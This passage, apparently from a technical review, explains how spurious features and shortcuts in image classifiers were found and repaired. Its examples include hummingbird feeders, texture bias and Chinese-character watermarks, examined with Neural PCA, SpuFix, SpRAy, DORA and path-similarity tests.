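In the invented example from earlier, suppose half of the training photographs show a hummingbird at a feeder, with contributions (6, 4), and half show one at a flower, with contributions (6, 0). The average is (6, 2), for an average logit of 8. The photographs differ only in the feeder, so the first component is the feeder. It contributes +2 relative to the average when a feeder is present and −2 when it is absent. The bird adds the same 6 points to every photograph, so its contribution appears only in the average.

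A spurious feature would disappear in the same way if it were equally strong in every training photograph, so the method works best for features that appear in only some of them. In the real training set, about 15% of the hummingbird photographs show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one.

Next, Neuhaus and colleagues generate a picture for each component. They start from a uniformly gray picture g and search for the change δ that raises the component most:

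z_l = g + argmax α_l(g + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 30

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a limit of 30 allows a typical change of about 20 brightness levels out of 255. The limit is low because larger changes lead to exaggerated pictures. Starting from gray favors no object at the outset. If the search started from a photograph of a feeder, it might only strengthen the feeder already there.

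With an ordinary network, this search would produce the noise described earlier. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore use an adversarially robust network, which has learned to classify pictures correctly even after an algorithm has slightly altered them to cause errors. Faint noise changes such a network's logits less, so the search has to produce something recognizable to raise them. The search then needs no image generator or penalty on sharp changes, which leaves less doubt about where a feature came from.

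The robust network classifies only 57.4% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network of the same design, so few people would deploy it. Its prototypes are useful in practice only if more accurate networks have the same faults.

### Labeling the components

Looking at all 2,048 components of every class would take far too long. Neuhaus and colleagues generated pictures for the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten with the highest predicted probability for the class. They had generated each picture to maximize its component, not this probability. If a picture shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still assigns a high probability to hummingbird, the feeder is probably a harmful feature.

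For each of the ten components, a person saw the generated picture, the five training photographs with the highest α_l, and heat maps of the regions that raised the component. The person marked a component as spurious only if all of these conditions held:

- the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object;
- the same thing appeared in all five photographs;
- the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object.

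This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The first labeler, a machine learning researcher, marked 337 components. A second person checked them and rejected 15, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

These findings rest on training photographs as well as generated pictures, because the components come from the photographs and the labelers looked at both. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the components and the photographs are in principle enough to identify a spurious feature, and the generated picture mainly helps to judge how harmful the feature is. Someone who has a model but not its training data could not use this method.

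An earlier search of ImageNet by Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi shows why it helps to separate the components. They examined the five features with the largest average contribution to each class. With looser criteria, they reported more spurious features (630 in 357 classes), but they missed the feeder. On their network, the top five features for "hummingbird" were most active on much the same photographs, none of which revealed the problem. Neural PCA is based on differences between photographs, so its components are less likely to duplicate each other.

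### Photographs with the feature but not the object

To test whether the features cause errors, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contain the feature but not the class object. They sorted the 9 million photographs in the OpenImages collection by the value of a component and examined the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept the photographs that lacked the class object but that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class. For the classes they examined most closely, this left between 77 photographs ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car").

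All four networks classified graffiti as "freight car", and they classified eucalyptus and other plants as "koala". They also classified some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

Many of the photographs for "hummingbird" showed red flowers instead of feeders. OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, and these feeders often have parts that imitate flowers. Neuhaus and colleagues found more photographs of feeders on Flickr. The generated picture also contained traces of red flowers, so someone who concluded "feeder" from it would have been right but would have identified only part of what triggers the class.

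They then built a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Two people had to agree that a photograph contained the feature and lacked the class object, and at least two of the four networks had to assign it to the class. Because this last condition selects for errors, the dataset shows that they happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

In a much smaller test, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of feeders without hummingbirds, buildings and canals without gondolas, and US flags without flagpoles, without using a model to select them. The robust network classified six of the feeders as "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes as "gondola" and seven of the flags as "flagpole". With only ten photographs per class, the true rates could be quite different, but the errors are clearly not rare.

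The measure used to compare networks, called AUC, is the chance that a network gives a random test photograph of the class a higher probability for that class than a random photograph showing only the spurious feature. A network that doesn't rely on the feature should score close to 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The robust network averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes. For "Band Aid" it scored 0.246, so photographs showing only the spurious feature usually got a higher probability for the class than photographs of a Band Aid.

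| Network | Training data | Accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC after the SpuFix repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The better networks rely less on the spurious features, but they all still rely on them to some extent. The ImageNet-21k dataset has many more classes than ordinary ImageNet, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Training on it rewards distinguishing a feeder from a hummingbird, which probably explains much of the improvement. But after further training on ordinary ImageNet, some of these networks still have an AUC as low as 0.5 for classes such as "flagpole" and "bakery".

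A high AUC can be misleading because it only compares two groups of photographs. The ConvNeXt-L with extra training data has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". The result was worse for "puck", where every photograph without a puck was classified as "puck". The puck is often tiny or invisible among the ice hockey players in the training photographs, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the object was never learned.

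Some of the carryover comes from how the dataset was built, since three ordinary networks helped select its photographs. But VOLO and BEiT make the same kinds of errors, and they weren't used in the selection. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the training set rather than any particular network. If so, a prototype from one network can point to likely errors in another network trained on the same data.

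*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) tested some of these components in another way, using an image generator to edit photographs of other classes so that a component increased. Raising one "great white shark" component in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator changed the surface of the water. The model then classified both pictures as "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. Edited pictures are less realistic than photographs, but they make it easier to isolate the cause, because most of the scene stays the same.

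### SpuFix

Once people have labeled the spurious components, Neuhaus and colleagues can reduce their effect without retraining the network. Their repair, SpuFix, subtracts every positive contribution from a spurious component:

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0)

where the sum runs over the spurious components of class k. In the invented example, a feeder without a bird has a hummingbird logit of 4, and the best rival class scores 3. The feeder component contributes +2, so SpuFix lowers the logit to 2 and the model no longer outputs "hummingbird". A real hummingbird at a feeder drops from 10 to 8, which is still easily enough. The repair removes only the part of the feeder's contribution that exceeds the class average, so half of the feeder's 4 points remain.

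To repair a different network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for a direction in that network's feature space along which values rise and fall with α_l across the class's training photographs. They then remove the positive contributions along that direction. The repair requires no new labels.

For the robust network, the AUC improved in 95 of the 100 classes, and for "flagpole" it rose from 0.279 to 0.819. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell by 0.6 points. Some of the answers it lost had been right for the wrong reason, because in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam" the object is often not visible in the cropped test photographs. The better networks lost almost no accuracy, but their AUC also improved much less.

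The same components determine both which photographs are in Spurious ImageNet and what the repair removes, so the dataset is not a fully independent test of the repair. On the 30 photographs collected without a model, which avoid this problem, SpuFix reduced errors from six to three for "hummingbird", from eight to four for "gondola" and from seven to none for "flagpole". Removing the suspected cause removed many of the errors, which also supports the original diagnosis.

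### Similar findings in newer models

Vision transformers work quite differently from the ResNet50 that Neuhaus and colleagues searched, but they can learn the same spurious features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces the internal features behind seven classes already known to have this problem. It identifies spurious features including bird feeders in "hummingbird", graffiti in "freight car" and eucalyptus in "koala", and describes how to switch them off. This is evidence that the problem persists in newer designs, but it doesn't show that a prototype would have revealed it, since the search began with known cases.

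CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, and it seems to respond to parts of those names. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin and colleagues generated pictures that CLIP, but not an ordinary ImageNet network, assigned to a class with high probability. The pictures showed a waffle for "waffle iron", a stone bridge for "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table for "wooden spoon".

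Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs of these things on the web, and CLIP made the same errors. CLIP also classified 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts as "steel arch bridge". Few other generated pictures have led to a measured error rate on photographs that nobody had selected to show the error. However, the method finds only errors that the two networks don't share, so it would probably miss the hummingbird feeder if both had learned from ImageNet.

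Two newer methods search for words instead of pixels and use an image generator to turn the words into pictures. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a prompt until the generated pictures strongly activate a class or an internal feature. For "dog sled", it visualized the five most active features in a robust network, and none of the five pictures contained a sled. Singla and Feizi had already labeled all five features as spurious, so this result agrees with their finding but is not a new discovery.

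In 15 classes where the network relied mainly on the object, it recognized 86 out of 100 pictures generated from the class name alone and 88 out of 100 generated from the optimized prompts. In another 15 classes, where it relied on spurious features, the numbers were 43 and 63. So when the network has learned roughly the intended concept, the class name is already a good prompt, but otherwise the search can find a better one. The results varied widely between classes. Because all the pictures were generated, the numbers don't measure how often the network would misclassify real photographs.

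*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs even less access, using only the model's output probabilities. A language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, depending on whether the last picture raised the probability of the class. For a ResNet50, water, waves or sea animals often triggered "snorkel". For a vision transformer, scenes of someone typing triggered "space bar", whether or not the key was visible. These are individual examples, and the paper does not count errors on real photographs.

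The Waterbirds dataset, in which the background is a known spurious feature, allows a more quantitative test of both methods. UNBOX found the words "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used such words to sort the training photographs into groups, then retrained a classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.5% with the words from DEXTER and 88.6% with those from UNBOX. Retraining with the correct group labels gave 89.9%, so the words were about as useful as the labels. But both methods can miss features that are hard to put into words. UNBOX did not settle on a good description for "howler monkey", and its developers suspect that the network relies on subtle textures in the foliage.

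Models that answer questions about pictures in ordinary language have similar problems. *SpurLens* (2025) tests several of them on the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet by comparing how often they recognize an object with and without a cue that often accompanies it. For "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up in photographs, the largest gap among 32 possible cues was 22 points for Llama 3.2 and 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini. Reporting only the largest gap for each class exaggerates the effect. GPT-4 suggested the cues, so no prototype was involved.

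*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) directly compared such suggestions with generated pictures. For each of 380 kinds of object, including the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might make the tested model report the object when it is absent. One version of the method used these descriptions to search the web for photographs. The other generated pictures from the descriptions and adjusted them until the tested model answered "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" while a separate object detector found no leopard. It then searched for photographs that resembled the adjusted pictures.

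For the model PaliGemma, the descriptions alone led to 1,892 groups of similar photographs that caused the error, and the adjusted pictures led to 3,895. People would be unlikely to guess some of the additional groups. PaliGemma falsely detected a leopard in photographs of beads, and another model falsely detected a dam in photographs of cartoon frogs and bare feet. Augustin and colleagues checked 3,800 of the PaliGemma photographs by hand and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the errors were real.

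The search deliberately keeps the object out of these pictures, so they are not quite class prototypes. It looks for pictures outside C that the model still assigns to the class. This finds a class extension more directly than generating the highest-scoring picture, which may well include the object and hide that something else would have been enough.

The photographs that Augustin and colleagues found with one model also caused errors in other models, but at very different rates, averaging 11% for Llama 3.2 and 60% for the most susceptible model. The researchers also trained PaliGemma on some of the photographs, which raised its accuracy on a separate set of difficult cases from 56.4% to 68.0% but slightly lowered its performance on several other tasks.

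## How texture bias and watermark shortcuts were found

Researchers often cite texture bias and watermark shortcuts, two of the best-known faults in image classifiers, as reasons to look inside a model. However, a behavioral test established the texture bias, and later work disputes how strong it is. Researchers found watermark shortcuts by examining how models reach their outputs, at first by explaining outputs for individual photographs. They later used generated pictures to find one of these shortcuts, when part of it was already public knowledge.

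### Texture or shape

Before 2018, a common view was that a network recognizes a car by combining edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and then combining the parts. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, listed visualizations of networks' later layers among the evidence for this view, because they often highlight object parts. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same feature detectors at every position in a picture.) But these visualizations don't show how much the arrangement of the parts matters. A wheel detector looks the same whether recognition depends on the wheels being under a car or just on some wheels being present.

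Before anyone had measured a texture bias, researchers had seen signs of it in how networks behaved. Networks could classify pictures that kept an object's textures but not its overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate distant parts of a picture. The correct class was among this network's five highest logits for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

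Geirhos and colleagues measured it with pictures in which shape and texture point to different classes:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An elephant texture was a patch of skin, and a bottle texture was many bottles side by side.
2. They used only pictures that four ImageNet networks all classified correctly.
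3. They combined objects and textures from different categories with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. This gave 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin.
4. Ten people and the four networks assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second.
5. They counted the answers that matched the shape (n_s) and those that matched the texture (n_t), and calculated the shape share as n_s / (n_s + n_t).

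The shape share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People classified the image of a cat with elephant skin as a cat, while ResNet-50 classified it as an elephant.

To find out whether the cause was the network design or the training data, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape share of 81%. It was also more robust to almost every image distortion they tried, except blurring. The same design can therefore learn to rely on either shape or texture, and training on ordinary ImageNet seems to favor texture because texture is enough to do well on it.

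Texture is an unusual shortcut. Elephant skin is part of an elephant, so it isn't a spurious feature in the sense used by Neuhaus and colleagues. A network that relies on skin texture mostly makes mistakes when the texture is missing, distorted or on a different object.

Class prototypes might have given a hint of texture bias. The repeated ostrich heads that Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove from their pictures are roughly what we would expect from a network that relies little on overall shape. But a prototype alone could not have shown whether the repetition came from the network or from the search that produced the pictures.

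### The dispute over texture bias

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the experiment's design. The texture pictures also contained colors and pieces of outline, so an answer that matched the texture may have depended on those instead. Style transfer spread the texture across the whole image, including the background, while the shape took up only part of it. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

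They also object that a forced choice measures which cue a network follows when cues conflict, not how much it needs each cue on ordinary photographs. Their experiment suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges, and to suppress color, they converted the photographs to grayscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

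| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. However, the alterations compared across the columns weren't equally strong. By their own measures, a filter almost identical to the one in this test left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. Comparing the rows is safer because people and networks were tested on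 the same altered photographs. When the pieces were small, the basic ResNet-50's performance dropped far more than people's did.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes how the 2018 experiment counted answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues ran a larger set of convolutional networks on the 1,280 images and let them choose from all their classes instead of a short list. On average, the top answer matched the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither. The shape share is calculated only from the remaining quarter, so it doesn't show how often a network gets either the shape or the texture right. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape share, 80%, as one that gets 80% and 20% right. People had trouble with the images too. Their agreement about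 the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 images in 20 classes. They chose ten classes that are easy to recognize by shape, such as clocks, and ten that are easy to recognize by texture, such as strawberries, and made pictures that contain only that cue. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among all the logits, so a correct class in second place counts as 1/2. Texture accounts for 0.49 of a ResNet-50's total score on this test, compared with 0.77 on the original images. But no picture in the new test forces a choice between two cues, and the shapes and textures come from different classes. The test therefore measures how well a network can use each cue, which is somewhat different from measuring which cue it prefers.

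Some of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. The texture images used in 2018 included rows of whole bottles, which contain plenty of local shape. Both the original result and that of Burgert and colleagues are consistent with a network that relies mainly on small pieces of an image, but the claim that such networks recognize textures rather than shapes now looks too strong. If years of purpose-built experiments have not settled what to call the learned concept, a person looking at a prototype full of elephant-like fragments is unlikely to settle it either.

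### Source tags on photographs of horses

The watermark shortcuts were first found through explanations of single photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small patches of a picture statistically and then takes a weighted sum. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. The neural network had the higher average score, 72.1 out of 100 against 60.0, but the two were nearly tied on horses, at 81.6 and 80.5.

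The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, the backward procedure that PCX also uses. It divides the output in proportion to what each input contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j, and the inner sum runs over all units that feed into j. If a unit has a relevance of 9 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 3. The total stays the same at every step, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the output.

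For horses, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag from the same online picture library. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags, although the dataset had been a standard benchmark for years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited some pictures to check the explanation. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network. The heatmaps revealed the Fisher vector classifier's harmful reliance on the tag before anyone had reported errors from it. The ordinary test could not have revealed this because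 its photographs carried the same tags.

### From many heatmaps to a picture of a class

Looking through heatmaps one at a time takes a lot of work, so the same researchers developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them:

1. Make a heatmap for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 values.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and write the links as a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 otherwise. Let D be the matrix with each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal, and calculate the eigenvalues of L = D − W.
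4. Look for a sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests how many groups there are, and a person then inspects the groups.

Suppose there are only four heatmaps, and each has a link to just one other. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two separate pairs. Groups in real data usually have a few links between them, so the first eigenvalues are close to zero instead of exactly zero. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which works in much the same way.)

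SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier recognized horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in portrait photographs, and by the tag in landscape ones. This confirmed what the researchers had seen in single heatmaps and gave a rough global explanation of the class using only local explanations.

SpRAy's one new discovery was that the neural network had learned to use padding at the image border as evidence for "aeroplane". The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of airplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers had missed the problem when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which supports the diagnosis.

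The tag and the padding have fairly fixed positions, which suits SpRAy because it compares heatmaps point by point. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) point out in *DORA* that SpRAy may miss artifacts that vary in shape or position. PCX should do better on these, because it clusters photographs by which features contributed instead of where they were.

### Chinese characters in ImageNet

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has far more classes and photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Some of ImageNet's "carton" photographs have watermarks in Chinese characters. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), Anders and colleagues used SpRAy to find that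 a widely used VGG-16 network treats these characters as evidence for "carton". Many of the same photographs also have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner, but the network probably did not learn to use these because the usual preprocessing crops off the corners.

Anders and colleagues started from local explanations because, they argued, global methods measure only the effect of features that someone has already thought of and so cannot discover unknown ones. That is true of methods that test a network for a chosen concept, such as stripes. It is less clearly true of generated pictures, because the search that produces them does not require anyone to name a feature first. Anders and colleagues list generated pictures among the global methods but do not discuss them separately in this argument.

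DORA provides a test of this point. It examines a layer of a network without using any photographs, and Bykov, Deb and colleagues applied it to the 512 features just before the final weighted sum in a ResNet-18:

1. They generated five pictures for each feature with the method of Olah and colleagues.
2. They recorded how active all 512 features were, on average, on each feature's pictures. Each feature thus got a list of 512 numbers.
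3. They calculated the distance between every two features as √((1 − cos θ) / 2), where θ is the angle between their lists. The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction.
4. They ran a standard outlier detection method, set to flag about 1% of the features as unlike the rest.

The pictures for flagged feature 154 contained patterns that looked like Chinese characters. To test whether the feature responded to them, the researchers added random Chinese characters to ordinary photographs. Given one photograph with characters and one without, the feature was more active on the one with characters 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.94). Several of the features closest to it responded the same way.

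They then had the network classify the pictures they had generated for this group of features. The most common answers were "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". The pictures they generated for the logits of these classes also showed clear character-like patterns. This is direct evidence that class prototypes can reveal, without any photographs, a wrong concept that a network has actually learned.

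The watermark case is weaker evidence that class prototypes can reveal an unknown shortcut. Bykov, Deb and colleagues already knew about the watermarks and the "carton" class from earlier work, so they knew what such patterns might mean. They also looked at the class prototypes only after the features had led them to those classes. Someone who started from 1,000 class prototypes might have noticed the characters, but nobody reported doing so.

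The same analysis of other networks shows that a person still has to judge which outliers are unwanted. In MobileNetV2, 13 of 1,280 features were outliers, and four of them seemed to detect Chinese characters. In DenseNet-121, the method flagged ten features, including one for Chinese characters, but it flagged a detector of Latin letters only after the researchers widened the search to 35 features. In CLIP, the strongest outlier detected white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but natural things. The method also assumes that unwanted features are unusual. If a large share of a layer's features responded to watermarks, those features would no longer stand out.

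It can help to use generated pictures instead of photographs. For example, one feature in CLIP responds to *Star Wars*. The picture generated for this feature reveals that, but the ImageNet photographs that activate it most do not, because ImageNet has no pictures of *Star Wars*.

The detectors can also remain after further training. Bykov, Deb and colleagues trained the DenseNet-121 further on chest X-rays, which changed all of its weights. Its Latin letter detector still had an AUC of 0.81, down from 0.84. The researchers do not report whether the detector affected any diagnosis.

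### How many classes respond to the characters

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) measured how widespread the problem is. They copied 998 ImageNet photographs and added a string of seven random Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters or digits at a random position in each copy. For each class in 20 networks, they calculated how well the logit separates the copies from the originals.

Any text covers part of the picture, so the other scripts were a useful comparison. Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits drew the strongest responses from classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is reasonable evidence. The response to Chinese characters was much stronger, and the affected classes included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no natural connection to text. Nearly all the networks had such classes. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 logits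 were sensitive to Chinese characters.

The 285 classes are those whose logits reliably rise or reliably fall when the characters appear, whether or not GoogLeNet's answer changes. In Neuhaus and colleagues' terms, a feature that raises a logit this way may be spurious without being harmful.

In 2022, Zhiheng Li and colleagues added transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's test photographs, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.6%, according to Bykov and colleagues. Bykov and colleagues suggest that the sensitive logits could be the reason. Some of the drop may have come from the watermarks covering part of each photograph, so 10.6% is best treated as an upper limit on how much the learned link with Chinese characters lowers accuracy on those photographs. Researchers had already identified the shortcut in the "carton" class before Li and colleagues measured these errors.

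Removing one shortcut may make a model rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports an experiment with pictures of birds in which the background indicated the class 95% of the time and a "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark did so 90% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures used both. It got 98.9% of ordinary test pictures right, but only 66.5% in the worst group. Discouraging it from using the background during training lowered its accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Discouraging it from using the watermark lowered its accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. It therefore makes sense to generate the prototype again after a repair.

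### A fault that an outside test revealed

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found a fault in a pneumonia detector when they tested it on X-rays from other hospitals. *DORA* cites this case as an example of an unwanted concept, which it describes as tokens in the images.

An image feature unrelated to the lungs can help a network predict pneumonia. Suppose that the training data includes 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, with 300 cases of pneumonia at hospital A and 20 at hospital B. A network that uses only a marker identifying the hospital, and gives every X-ray from A a higher score than any from B, has an AUC of about 0.76 on the combined data. On X-rays from either hospital alone, its AUC is 0.5, which is chance level. The problem would show up on X-rays from a third hospital, but not on a random test set drawn from the original two.

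Such a test measures the errors directly and doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular feature. But it needs labelled data from elsewhere, and a low score doesn't identify the cause. A prototype can suggest a cause without any new data, but it can't measure the errors.

The table compares this case with the others. Only three of the listed faults were found using generated pictures without photographs of the class: the arm, the face, and the Chinese characters in classes other than "carton".

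| Learned concept | Tool that revealed it | Local or global | Data needed | Fault seen before the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell with an arm attached | Generated class picture | Global | None | Yes, but nobody reported testing for errors |
| Academic gown with a light-skinned face | Generated class picture | Global | None for this class | Yes, though only the confusion with mortarboards has good support |
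| Hummingbird or feeder | Neural PCA, with photographs and generated pictures | Global | Training photographs | Yes |
| Texture, or small pieces, more than overall shape | Images with conflicting cues | Neither (behavioral test) | Specially made images | No, errors on sketches were already public |
| Horse or source tag | Heatmaps inspected by hand, then SpRAy | Local, then global | Photographs of the class | Yes |
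| Airplane or blue padding | SpRAy | Global, built from local | Photographs of the class | Yes |
| Carton or Chinese characters | SpRAy | Global, built from local | Photographs of the class | Yes |
| Monitor, broom or apron, or Chinese characters | DORA | Global | None to find it, edited photographs to confirm it | Partly, since the "carton" case was already public |
| Pneumonia or tokens in the X-ray | Test at other hospitals | Neither (behavioral test) | Labelled X-rays from other hospitals | No |

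## Whether a prototype shows how ordinary inputs are judged

Prototypes can reveal a wrong concept only if the inputs that a model scores highest show what drives it on ordinary inputs. A few successes can't establish this without a count of the odd-looking prototypes that didn't lead to a real fault. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) challenged the assumption in *Don't trust your eyes*. They measured how differently a standard network processes visualizations and photographs, and proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest guarantees almost nothing about its values elsewhere. Tagade and Rumbelow designed their method in 2023 partly as a reply to an early version of that paper, and it answers much of the objection about processing but not the proof. A prototype is therefore a reasonable way to suggest that a model has learned a wrong concept, but the lack of a suspicious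 one is poor evidence that it hasn't.

### Comparing activity layer by layer

The check that Geirhos and colleagues introduced, path similarity, relies on the fact that pictures of one class share features. Cats have paws and airplanes have wings, so two photographs of cats should activate some of the same units in each layer. A visualization that explains how the network recognizes cats should activate those units too. For every layer, the researchers compared the activity caused by

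- two photographs of the same class,
- two photographs of different classes, and
- a visualization of a class and a photograph of that class.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the units by activity and calculates how well two orderings agree. Identical orderings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. They then rescaled the result:

normalized similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

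Here s_vis is the similarity between visualizations and photographs of their own class, s_same is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A visualization scores 1 if it resembles its class as much as a real photograph of that class does, and 0 if it resembles it no more than a photograph of another class does.

For example, suppose a layer has four units and a photograph of a cat gives them activities of 9, 6, 2 and 0. A second cat gives 7, 8, 1 and 0, which has a rank correlation of 0.8 with the first. An airplane gives 9, 0, 2 and 5, which has a correlation of 0.2 with the first cat. A visualization of "cat" gives 90, 20, 10 and 40, which has a correlation of 0.4 with the first cat, so its normalized similarity is (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.33. The visualization's much larger activities don't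 affect the result because rank correlation depends only on their order.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), using ten random ImageNet classes and ten visualizations per class, made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. They chose class logits rather than features inside the network because it is clear what a class logit is supposed to respond to. They compared only a sample of the photographs because they estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years.

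In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the normalized similarity was close to zero. A visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of flowers or pizza were. Similarity rose in the last third, but some rise is expected because the search maximizes a logit that the network calculates directly from its last features. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activity in late layers doesn't prove that the activity arose in the same way. Two other measures of similarity gave the same overall result.

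To test whether the visualizations failed simply because they are unlike the training data, the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder, and networks typically lose 10 to 15 points of accuracy on it. NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same kind of object were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change in the source of the pictures is therefore not enough to explain the result, although visualizations may differ from photographs far more than NINCO does from ImageNet.

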